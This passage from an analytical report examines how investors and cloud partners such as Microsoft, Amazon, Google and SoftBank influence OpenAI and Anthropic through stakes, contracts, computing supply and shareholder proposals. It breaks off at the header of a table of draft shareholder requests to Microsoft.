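Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic would rise to 23.6% if it converted all its notes, but the notes convert only while the stake is at or below 12%. Amazon could have waived that cap for the IPO but chose not to. It already holds 14.6%, so it apparently can't convert the rest unless it waives the cap or its stake falls to 12%.

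Anthropic also published its investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Google and the chip company Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the conditions for releasing the partners' money are commercial. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outside investors can't tell how hard they are to meet.

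As Zinner points out, these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, but this doesn't show that the suppliers have used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Even without such pressure, the revenue targets could affect safety, because a lab that needs more sales to unlock funding has a reason to release products sooner.

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia now each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Their shareholders are therefore indirectly invested in two competing labs. None of the three companies is publicly known to have a seat on either lab's board.

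### What US investigators found in the contracts

The best evidence about rights that don't come with shares is from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study.

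The companies supplied answers and internal documents until September 2024. FTC staff combined these with public information to write *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). To protect trade secrets, they removed many details and often reported only that "at least one" partnership had a particular term, so readers frequently can't tell which company has a given right. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

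Some partners had a formal opportunity to influence their lab. In at least one partnership, the cloud company's senior executives could consult with or advise the lab. At least one lab also had to give its partner advance notice of important decisions. The partner couldn't block them, but it could object before the lab committed to them. The staff found that companies differed in how much they used such rights.

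Other terms limited how labs could sell their models. At least one lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as recent as those it sold directly. It couldn't release a new model on its own service before releasing it on the partner's. This requirement was meant to protect the partner's sales, but it also gave the partner some influence over timing.

The partners also got a lot of information. At least one could see its lab's customer count and week-to-week changes in revenue. Several had access to models, training methods or source code, and some partnerships let the companies place engineers in each other's teams. One respondent called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

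A partner may therefore know much more about an unreleased model than the lab's financial investors do. The partner's shareholders can't see this information, but they can ask the partner's directors whether anyone at the company reviews it for safety concerns.

The staff did not list a right to stop the release of an unsafe model among the key terms. They were mainly studying competition, so they may not have looked for one, and the companies have renegotiated a lot since September 2024. Still, if the partners had wanted such a right, their contracts would have been the natural place to put it.

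### How the UK regulator judged the partnerships

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked more directly at how much power the partners have. It can review a deal that gives one company material influence over another, or a move from material influence to de facto control (deciding the other company's policy in practice) or full legal control. It can do so only if the company being acquired has enough UK turnover or the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.

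A company can gain material influence over another with a fairly small holding. Under the CMA's guidance, a holding of more than 25% of the votes is likely to give it that influence, and the regulator may examine holdings of 15% or more. Contracts can also contribute. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA used its review of Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral AI to set out how contracts might give a partner material influence. The CMA accepted that Microsoft did not have material influence over Mistral.

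The CMA began examining Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. It suspected that Microsoft had played an important part in his return, and wanted to know whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it.

In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out three possible sources of power: Microsoft's investment and role in OpenAI's governance, its supply of computing power, and its rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology. Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence since 2019.

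Computing power seems to have been a major factor in the decision. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier, but in January 2025 it agreed to a right of first refusal on most new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. The CMA noted that this made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft. OpenAI also decided for itself which models to develop and what research to pursue. Macfarlanes, another law firm, points out that OpenAI pursued deals that might not suit Microsoft, such as one with Apple.

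The CMA had no power to review the partnership because Microsoft had not moved up to a higher level of control, and it was too late to review Microsoft's 2019 acquisition of material influence. Joel Bamford, who ran the CMA's merger work, said the decision did not give the partnership "a clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. Microsoft's influence is probably weaker now than in March 2025, because it has lost its right of first refusal and its exclusive licence.

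In September 2024, the CMA found that it could not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was not above the £70 million threshold then in force and the companies' combined share of supply was below 25%. It therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In November, it found that Google's investment and commercial agreements had not given it material influence over Anthropic.

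The CMA decided whether Microsoft and Google had influence over their AI partners, but not whether Amazon did, so its decisions don't mean that Microsoft has more power over OpenAI than Amazon has over Anthropic. All three decisions also predate the much larger investments of 2026.

### Why a partner might want fewer rights

A regulator deciding whether one company controls another will count board seats and vetoes as evidence. For a partner that already gets income, technology and information through contracts, another governance right may add little but increase the risk of a long investigation. The CMA took 15 months to decide that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

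Microsoft's history with OpenAI's board fits this explanation. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but according to the CMA it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. After the November 2023 crisis, Microsoft took a non-voting observer's seat instead.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while the CMA and the FTC were both examining the partnership. News reports linked the decision to antitrust scrutiny, while Microsoft said OpenAI's new board had made enough progress that an observer was unnecessary. Both explanations may be true. Microsoft lost less by leaving than it might seem. According to the FTC, a spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI and promised regular meetings that would cover safety and security.

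US law gives partners similar reasons for caution. The Clayton Act limits when one person can sit on the boards of two competing companies. One director served on both Microsoft's and OpenAI's boards for more than three years, until 2023. Companies must also generally notify the antitrust agencies before buying a large amount of voting shares, but not before buying non-voting shares.

Non-voting shares also protect the lab, which may not want a competitor to vote on its directors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own AI models, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that their multiple roles create conflicts of interest. Antitrust law is therefore probably only part of the reason the partners have no votes. Lichtenberg mentions an older example, in which Microsoft rescued Apple in 1997 by buying non-voting shares.

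This creates a problem for shareholders who want a partner to supervise its lab more closely. If they ask Microsoft to negotiate a veto over unsafe models, its directors can reasonably reply that regulators might treat the veto as a step towards control. Regulators might also suspect Microsoft of using safety as an excuse to hold back a competitor's product.

The objection applies less to more limited rights. Microsoft could ask to see OpenAI's incident reports, or ask OpenAI to let an independent evaluator test each model and decide whether it meets an agreed standard. Neither right would let Microsoft itself choose when OpenAI releases a product. But partners can't escape scrutiny just by avoiding formal rights, because the CMA also examined Microsoft's supply of computing power and its licence.

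### Could Microsoft make OpenAI delay a model?

Suppose Microsoft's engineers test a new OpenAI model before its release and find that it readily helps users break into hospital networks. Microsoft's board wants OpenAI to delay the release by three months to fix the problem. OpenAI's management thinks its existing safeguards are good enough and wants to go ahead.

Microsoft's shares give it no vote on releases and no realistic way to change the board. Its known consent rights protect it only as a financial investor.

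Microsoft's best legal argument might come from the agreement that OpenAI's products launch first on Azure. Microsoft could refuse to host a model and argue that OpenAI therefore couldn't launch it elsewhere. The published terms make an exception if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft is unable to host the model, and here it would be able but unwilling.

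That argument would probably fail. Courts are often reluctant to let a company block a deal by refusing to do its own part, and the clause appears intended to win customers for Microsoft. The full contract may also deal with a refusal more clearly than the published summary does. Even if Microsoft had a good case, it would have to persuade a court to stop the launch, probably within days.

Microsoft may once have had a better way to influence OpenAI. In 2023 it described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, which reviewed models above agreed capability levels before their first release. If that board still exists and needs both companies' approval, Microsoft could block a release by withholding its approval. Neither company mentioned the board in the April 2026 terms.

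Otherwise Microsoft would have to persuade someone who can stop the release, most obviously the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Microsoft's engineers could give the committee detailed evidence that an ordinary investor couldn't, but the committee would be free to reject it.

Microsoft can insist on a delay only in its own products. Its licence lets it use OpenAI's models, and nothing in the published terms obliges it to put a new model into Copilot, its AI assistant, on the day OpenAI releases it. Waiting would delay access for some users, though anyone could still get the model from OpenAI. Microsoft's directors make this decision themselves, so shareholders can question them about it without asking them to control another company.

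## Influence through money and computing power

Microsoft can't order OpenAI to delay a model, but it provides OpenAI with computing power and customers, and OpenAI needed its consent to restructure in 2025. Bargaining leverage is the power to refuse something a lab needs, and a partner or investor can have a lot of it without holding any votes.

An investor's leverage depends on what the lab would do without that investor. Suppose a lab needs $10 billion by December, and the only other willing investor wants shares worth $1 billion more. The lab should accept demands from the first investor that cost it up to about $1 billion and reject anything more expensive. If ten investors offer the same price, it doesn't need to accept any demands. Leverage also requires the lab to believe that the investor would walk away if refused. If walking away would cost the investor $3 billion in lost business,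 the lab may assume the investor is bluffing.

Outsiders rarely see these negotiations, and a lab that does what an investor asks may have been planning to do it anyway. Some of the best evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026, because executives had to testify under oath about their private messages.

### How Microsoft helped to bring back Sam Altman

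On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. Its members accused him of a pattern of lying and had concerns about safety procedures. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on the decision.

By the next day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drafting papers for a new company to house Altman's team, according to documents described in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, to Brockman, who had left with him, and to any other OpenAI employee who wanted to leave. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

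Helen Toner, one of those three, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board. She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, which helped Altman demand his job back. Employees who resigned would no longer have to look for work or raise money for a new company, which might have persuaded some to stay. The directors therefore risked keeping control of a lab that had lost almost all its staff.

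Few other companies could have made the same offer. Microsoft had the computing power Altman's team would need, and its 2023 agreement with OpenAI gave it broad rights to use the lab's technology. The team could presumably have continued much of its work there, whereas at most other companies it would have had to start over.

Nadella also influenced who joined the new board. He acknowledged messages rejecting some candidates and approving others. GeekWire reported that he objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later became a director. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them. Legally, it could have, but it had just seen what Microsoft could do if it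 was unhappy.

He said he mostly proposed business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft had replaced directors who knew about AI safety with people who would protect its investment. Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, replied that the outgoing directors had formally appointed the new ones.

Microsoft's offer explains at most part of the result. Employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and that his dismissal put in doubt. The board also explained its decision badly. Nadella said he couldn't get a straight answer from it, and called the episode "amateur city". Many employees might have followed Altman to a new company even without Microsoft's involvement. Toner's account that Microsoft strengthened a revolt that had already begun seems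 the most plausible.

The judge dismissed some of Musk's claims against Microsoft in January 2026, in an order that FindLaw published. The jury found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so it didn't settle how much Microsoft's pressure mattered or whether it was improper.

Nadella acted within a day to protect a business that he thought would suffer if OpenAI's staff went elsewhere. According to Courthouse News, he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or xAI or starting a new company. Microsoft's shareholders may well have agreed with him, but the decision came too quickly for them to say so beforehand.

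### Investors with votes at Uber

The removal of Uber's founder in 2017 shows what investors in a private company can do when they also have votes. In June, after months of scandals, including allegations of sexual harassment, five large investors wrote to Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, and told him to resign. The five, who included the venture firm Benchmark and the fund manager Fidelity, together had about 40% of the votes, according to press reports at the time. Kalanick resigned within a day, though he kept his seat on the board.

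The investors might have lost a vote, because Kalanick and his allies also had a large share of the votes. But the investors didn't need to call one, because they could credibly threaten him with a long public fight at a company that wanted to raise more money and eventually list. In August, Benchmark showed that the threat was serious by suing Kalanick over three board seats he had gained the power to fill.

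Fidelity's part in this is a counterexample to the finding that mutual funds negotiate for ways to sell their shares and leave control of the board to other investors. Fidelity, which manages ordinary people's savings, helped remove the head of one of the world's most valuable private companies, although venture investors led the effort.

Fidelity also owns part of OpenAI but couldn't repeat this there, because OpenAI's investors don't elect its directors. Investors' main threat would be to refuse OpenAI more money, which would influence the company only if it couldn't raise the money elsewhere.

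### Money that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

Until October 2025, investors in OpenAI's for-profit business could receive profits only up to a cap, and anything left after all of them had reached their caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's cap was $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, according to a 2023 memo to its board that Musk's lawyers used at the trial. The cap would grow by 20% a year from 2025, roughly doubling in four years. David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness for Musk, calculated that OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay all its investors up to their caps.

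Newer investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap, and they made their funding conditional on getting them. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, in a round led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't complete its move to a for-profit structure within two years. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* described a slightly weaker right, held by only some investors, to renegotiate or withdraw their funds. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the contracts are private.

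The terms of the next round are much clearer because SoftBank, a listed company, published them. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes its agreement to invest up to $40 billion with co-investors, starting with $10 billion in April 2025. The second payment, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had restructured by the end of the year, but only $10 billion if it hadn't. SoftBank allowed a short extension into 2026 in some circumstances. Missing the deadline would have reduced the investment by as much as $20 billion, or half.

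OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, as TechInformed reported, and co-investors provided $11 billion across the round.

OpenAI's managers wanted to restructure even without pressure from SoftBank. They needed far more money than investors would provide in exchange for capped profits, and they wanted to be able to list the company's shares. A person close to OpenAI said that raising $40 billion under the old structure was "not achievable", according to a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times (2025). OpenAI's executives were also confident that their investors would stay if the restructuring ran late. The investors therefore mainly influenced the timing, because once OpenAI had accepted a deadline, it risked losing $20 billion if it missed it.

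The same deadline gave leverage to anyone else who could hold up the restructuring, including Microsoft, whose approval OpenAI needed. The Financial Times called Microsoft a key holdout in May 2025. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* summarised a later report that Microsoft was using its veto to get rid of a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had described AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Under the clause, OpenAI alone could decide when it had built AGI, and that decision could end or change Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

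Microsoft got much of what it wanted. In May it had offered to accept a smaller stake in exchange for access to technology developed after 2030. In October it received rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reached AGI. OpenAI also agreed to let an independent panel check any claim that it had built AGI. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, valued Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025).

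OpenAI had some leverage of its own, since Microsoft also wanted the restructuring to succeed and would gain a large uncapped stake. Microsoft gave up its right to be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and any claim to the technology in OpenAI's planned consumer devices. One analyst told Nolan that Microsoft had been struggling to supply enough computing power, so it may not have lost much.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had no money in OpenAI, but they could oppose its restructuring in court. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control over its business. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after both offices intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Others, including Musk and several nonprofits, were also pressing OpenAI to drop the plan, so the attorneys general may not have been solely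 responsible.

The two offices then negotiated the detailed conditions. OpenAI agreed to keep the Foundation in control, to protect its safety committee's power to stop a release, and to write that committee's approval right into a contract between the Foundation and the company. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or weakens its right to appoint directors. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The office can hire experts to examine a major transaction and charge the Foundation for their work.

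Despite these conditions, the investors got what they had negotiated. SoftBank's contract required a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall", meaning a change in how OpenAI divided its profits, but didn't require the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI could therefore give investors uncapped shares and still let the Foundation choose the directors, and SoftBank paid in full.

Investors could have used the same deadline to ask for the safety conditions that the attorneys general obtained, but as far as is publicly known, they didn't.

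### Investors in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He said this would oblige every government contractor to stop using Anthropic's products, though Anthropic argued that he could restrict their use only in contractors' defence work.

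Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), based on interviews with seven people, reported that several investors tried to calm the dispute. Amodei discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and, according to one source, were also looking for solutions with other investors. Some investors approached their contacts in the Trump administration.

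They wanted above all to prevent a ban covering all Pentagon contractors, because businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue and might avoid a company in conflict with the government. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of winning them over. One person called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem". But Reuters didn't report that anyone had threatened to withhold money or computing power, or had told Anthropic to drop its two restrictions.

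Other investors supported the company's position. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six Anthropic investors and found them divided. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic's business, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company. Anthropic had roughly 270 investors besides its largest backers, so they would have struggled to agree on a common demand.

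Amazon had the most obvious leverage because it supplied computing power as well as money, but it seems to have avoided taking sides. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Jassy declined to support the lab when it came up in a meeting with Hegseth. This may have been tactful rather than disloyal, since another investor said Anthropic had asked it to keep quiet. Amazon and Nvidia also belong to a trade group that wrote to the Pentagon to express concern, though the letter didn't name Anthropic.

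Amodei didn't give way, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two parallel designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

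The investors therefore failed to get the settlement they wanted. They may still have influenced Anthropic, because any settlement also needed the Pentagon's agreement. Anthropic kept talking to officials in March, perhaps partly because its investors asked it to, but it also had plenty of its own reasons.

Still, the investors had little to threaten Anthropic with. It had recently raised $30 billion, and the Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Some investors also recognised that Amodei would alienate employees and customers who admired his position if he appeared to give in. Staff seem to have had more leverage than investors both here and at OpenAI in 2023, probably because a leading lab can replace an investor much more easily than a team of experienced researchers.

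### Payments at milestones

Investors who release some of their money only after a lab reaches a target keep some leverage after signing the contract.

The chip company AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. If Anthropic installed fewer, it would get less money. The contract thus gives Anthropic a reason to use AMD's chips but no reason to test its models more carefully.

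| Money | What the lab or investor must do first |
|---|---|
| Thrive's option to put another $1 billion into OpenAI (2024) | OpenAI must reach an undisclosed revenue goal |
| Second payment from SoftBank and co-investors to OpenAI, up to $30 billion (2025) | OpenAI must restructure by the deadline, or the payment falls to $10 billion |
| SoftBank's further $30 billion for OpenAI (2026) | Meet customary closing conditions; SoftBank planned three equal payments on fixed dates |
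| $35 billion of Amazon's commitment to OpenAI (2026) | Conditions such as an OpenAI listing by the end of 2028 |
| AMD's purchase of up to $5 billion of Anthropic shares (2026) | AMD must deliver its chips and Anthropic must install them |
| Google's financing for Anthropic (2026) | Conditions that include revenue targets |

SoftBank's 2026 commitment gives it less continuing leverage over OpenAI than its 2025 one did. In February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion, subject to customary closing conditions, and planned to pay $10 billion on the first day of April, July and October, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Because this schedule doesn't depend on what OpenAI does, SoftBank would normally need to show that OpenAI had broken some other term before it could refuse to pay.

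SoftBank borrowed the first $10 billion, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Its lenders therefore had some indirect leverage too, since SoftBank might have struggled to pay on time if they had refused. But banks mainly care whether SoftBank can repay the loan, and other banks might have lent the money instead.

No publicly known funding or supply contract makes a frontier lab's access to money or computing power conditional on the lab meeting a safety standard, though confidential terms may. Suppliers have a reason not to ask for such a condition. AMD, for example, wants Anthropic to install its chips quickly, and a safety condition that delayed installation would also delay AMD's sales.

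A lab can also escape these conditions if it finds another way to get the money. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, AMD paid $2.5 billion for shares in a private sale alongside the IPO. According to Zinner, this counted towards AMD's $5 billion commitment, so meeting the first $2.5 billion of milestones will release no further money. Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the same time, which halved the $20 billion of conditional financing it still had to offer. Anthropic therefore received about $12.5 billion immediately without meeting the original conditions. The listing gave public investors a small say in Anthropic but reduced the leverage of AMD and Google, both of which are listed companies.

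### When leverage fails

An investor who refuses to fund a lab has less leverage when others are willing to take their place. In its October 2024 round, OpenAI was confident enough to ask investors not to fund its rivals. But Microsoft and Nvidia, which both took part in that round, agreed to invest in Anthropic about a year later. By autumn 2026 OpenAI had to accept a lower valuation than it wanted, so investors had regained some leverage, at least over the price.

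The same applies to computing power. When Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider, a threat to restrict OpenAI's supply would have been extremely serious. OpenAI now also buys from Microsoft's competitors, so it would be more likely to survive such a dispute. Suddenly losing Microsoft's data centres would still hurt it, because other suppliers might need months or years to build enough new ones.

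A lab with a lot of cash can also refuse investors' demands more easily. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its IPO and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion more from the IPO and the private sale. Together, these sums far exceed the $70.7 billion in contractual commitments, mostly for computing, due in the year after September 2026, so no single investor can credibly threaten to leave Anthropic short of money in that period.

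Anthropic's position could change later, because its longer-term commitments come to about $900 billion, most of which it will have to pay from sales or new funding. If revenue fell short, it would need its investors again, and suppliers could enforce their contractual rights over unpaid rent. An investor that wants safety terms would then have more leverage, but Anthropic might be less able to afford a delay.

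Finally, a partner that depends on a lab may not dare to use its leverage. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", because it had given OpenAI scarce computing power that Microsoft's own AI teams could have used. In an April 2022 email, he worried that Microsoft might become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. His job offers in November 2023 were partly a response to that dependence, since Microsoft could have lost the people behind its most important AI products.

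Amazon would also hurt itself if it cut off Anthropic's computing power to force it to delay a model. It would lose the largest user of its Trainium chips, which it designed as an alternative to Nvidia's, and damage the value of its own 14.6% stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's managers know this, so they would have good reason to doubt such a threat. Amazon could more credibly threaten to refuse something small, such as a discount on additional chips, but Anthropic could more easily do without it.

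## What shareholders in a partner may ask about its AI stake

A listed partner's managers decide whether to use any leverage it has over a lab. Shareholders who want a say in that decision can submit a proposal under Rule 14a-8. The rule currently requires them to have held at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, or a larger amount for less time. Each shareholder can submit only one proposal per meeting, of no more than 500 words.

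The rule also lists thirteen grounds on which a company can leave a proposal out of its voting papers. Three matter most for a minority stake in a lab: the company lacks the power to do what the shareholder wants, the stake is too small a part of its business, and the subject is ordinary business that managers should handle. The company has to show that any ground it uses applies.

### Whether the partner has the power

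Rule 14a-8(i)(6) lets a company exclude a proposal if, in the words of an SEC staff bulletin, it "would lack the power or authority to implement the proposal". Suppose a pension fund asks Microsoft to ensure that OpenAI never releases a model before an independent evaluator has tested it. Microsoft could probably exclude this proposal, because it doesn't choose OpenAI's directors and has no publicly known right to stop a release. Alphabet could not exclude the same proposal about Google DeepMind on this ground, because it owns DeepMind outright.

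Careful wording can often solve the problem. In another bulletin, *Shareholder Proposals*, SEC staff considered proposals requiring directors to be independent of the company. They rejected the argument that a company can't ensure the election of independent directors, but agreed that a board "lacks the power to ensure" that a director will stay independent at all times. A proposal was therefore safer if it gave the board a chance to replace a director who had lost their independence.

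A fund that holds Microsoft shares can ask Microsoft to request that OpenAI accept independent testing, to use any rights it has to press for this, and to tell shareholders how OpenAI answered. Microsoft can do all of these things, even though it can't guarantee how OpenAI will behave.

Existing contracts can cause the same difficulty, because SEC staff have accepted that a company may lack the power to do something that would breach them. A shareholder can usually avoid this objection by limiting the proposal to future agreements.

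### Whether the stake is big enough

Rule 14a-8(i)(5) lets a company exclude a shareholder proposal about operations that make up less than 5% of each of its total assets, net earnings and gross sales, unless the operations are "otherwise significantly related to the company's business".

The result of the 5% test for a stake in a private lab may depend on how the company values the stake. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI before the 2025 restructuring, which is 2% of the roughly $619 billion in total assets that Microsoft reported in June 2025. But the stake was worth about $135 billion after the restructuring, or 22% of the same total. The test's reference to assets suggests that it uses the value in the company's accounts, which can be far below what a buyer would pay.

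Microsoft would struggle to exclude a proposal on this ground whichever figure it chose, because so much of its AI and cloud business depends on OpenAI. A shareholder's proposal would therefore be stronger if it covered Microsoft's whole relationship with OpenAI and not just its stake. A company with $100 billion in assets that had invested $500 million in a lab and had no other dealings with it could exclude a proposal much more easily.

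A shareholder in that smaller investor might still argue that the stake matters for ethical reasons. That argument worked in 1985, when a federal court in Washington ordered the food company Iroquois Brands to include a proposal about the force-feeding of geese for pâté. Pâté brought in $79,000 of the company's $141 million in annual sales, but the court held that a subject could be significant without being economically important. In February 2025, SEC staff issued narrower guidance, under which a shareholder has to connect the social or ethical issue to a significant effect on the company's own business.

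### Whether it is ordinary business

Rule 14a-8(i)(7) lets companies exclude shareholder proposals about their "ordinary business operations". Shareholders can't sensibly vote on every supplier or product, so the rule leaves these decisions to managers. The SEC makes an exception for proposals on significant policy issues, but a company can still exclude one that would micromanage its work, for instance by prescribing exactly how engineers should test a model.

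Proposals about AI have often got past this filter. In January 2024, SEC staff refused to let Apple and Disney use it to exclude requests for reports on their use of AI. Under stricter guidance from February 2025, staff consider whether the policy issue is significant for the particular company, but AI clearly is for Microsoft. Its 2025 proxy statement included requests for reports on its oversight of AI data use and on the risk of censorship in generative AI (Microsoft, 2025).

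A company can more easily exclude a shareholder proposal about which products it sells. Trinity Church, a New York parish that owned Walmart shares, wanted a committee of Walmart's board to oversee the sale of products that might endanger the public, such as guns with high-capacity magazines. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Walmart exclude the proposal. Trinity had asked only for board oversight, but the court judged the proposal by its underlying subject, which it took to be what Walmart sold. Microsoft could make a similar argument about the models it offers through its cloud.

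### Berkshire Hathaway and PetroChina

In 2007, shareholders of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, voted on whether it should sell its $3.3 billion minority stake in PetroChina, a listed oil company, because PetroChina's state-owned parent did business in Sudan. The US accused Sudan's government of genocide in Darfur. The parent was China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC).

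Judith Porter, a semi-retired professor, owned ten of Berkshire's Class B shares, which together carried one-twentieth the vote of a single Class A share. She wanted Berkshire to stop investing in foreign companies that did things US presidents had forbidden American companies to do. The vote on her proposal was the first at a US company to concern Sudan, according to Institutional Shareholder Services' *Berkshire Agrees to Hold First U.S. Shareholder Vote on Sudan* (2007).

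SEC staff agreed that Berkshire could exclude the proposal because it was vague, a separate ground from the three above. Porter had deliberately written it broadly to cover future genocides, so it applied to all 8,936 existing executive orders and any later ones. Berkshire's finance chief argued that it could wipe out the company's foreign investments. Buffett put it to a vote anyway. "It's a subject some shareholders are interested in," he said, according to the Sudan Tribune's *US Billionaire Buffett welcomes discussion of PetroChina and Sudan* (2007). A proposal that Microsoft avoid all "unsafe AI companies" could be excluded for the same reason, so a fund should name OpenAI and say exactly what it wants.

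Berkshire argued that PetroChina itself had no operations in Sudan. Buffett wrote, in a letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that "subsidiaries have no ability to control the policies of their parent." Porter's husband replied that PetroChina and its parent, CNPC, shared some top managers and were really one corporation.

Shareholders rejected the proposal by 830,598 votes to 15,740, giving it just under 2% of the vote. Buffett said the margin would have been 25 to 1 without his own votes, according to the Sudan Tribune's *Berkshire shareholders reject PetroChina divestment for Darfur* (2007). This implies that he cast about half of all the votes and that the proposal would have lost badly without them.

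The day after the meeting, Buffett added that Berkshire couldn't influence PetroChina either. He had once told the company in a letter that issuing new shares was "a lousy idea", and it issued them anyway, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Buffett rebuffs efforts to rate corporate conduct*. Berkshire was PetroChina's second-largest shareholder, but it owned only 1.3%, while CNPC owned about 90%. Timothy Smith, who chaired an association of socially minded investors, disagreed with Buffett's general view and said many companies had come to treat such concerns as part of their duty to shareholders.

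Microsoft would find it harder to make Buffett's argument because it owns a much larger share of OpenAI than Berkshire did of PetroChina, and it also supplies the lab with computing power and customers. Still, the OpenAI Foundation can overrule Microsoft on most important questions, as CNPC could overrule Berkshire at PetroChina.

Berkshire could sell its PetroChina shares whether or not it could influence the company, and by October 2007 it had sold all of them. Buffett called this "100 percent a decision based on valuation", according to Reuters' *Buffett says has sold entire PetroChina stake* (2007). If so, Porter got the sale she wanted five months after losing the vote, but the vote didn't cause it. It's also unclear whether the sale helped anyone in Darfur, because other investors bought the shares and CNPC kept its control of PetroChina and its business in Sudan. Berkshire Hathaway's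 *Commentary as to Berkshire’s holdings in PetroChina Company Limited* had predicted that selling would do nothing to improve Sudan's behaviour.

### Six demands on Microsoft

Suppose a pension fund that owns Microsoft shares is worried about safety at OpenAI. The table lists six requests the fund could make, with rough judgements of whether the current rule would require Microsoft to put each to a vote and what Microsoft could do if it agreed.

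| Draft request to Microsoft's board | Chance of getting past the filters | What Microsoft could deliver |
|---|---|---|
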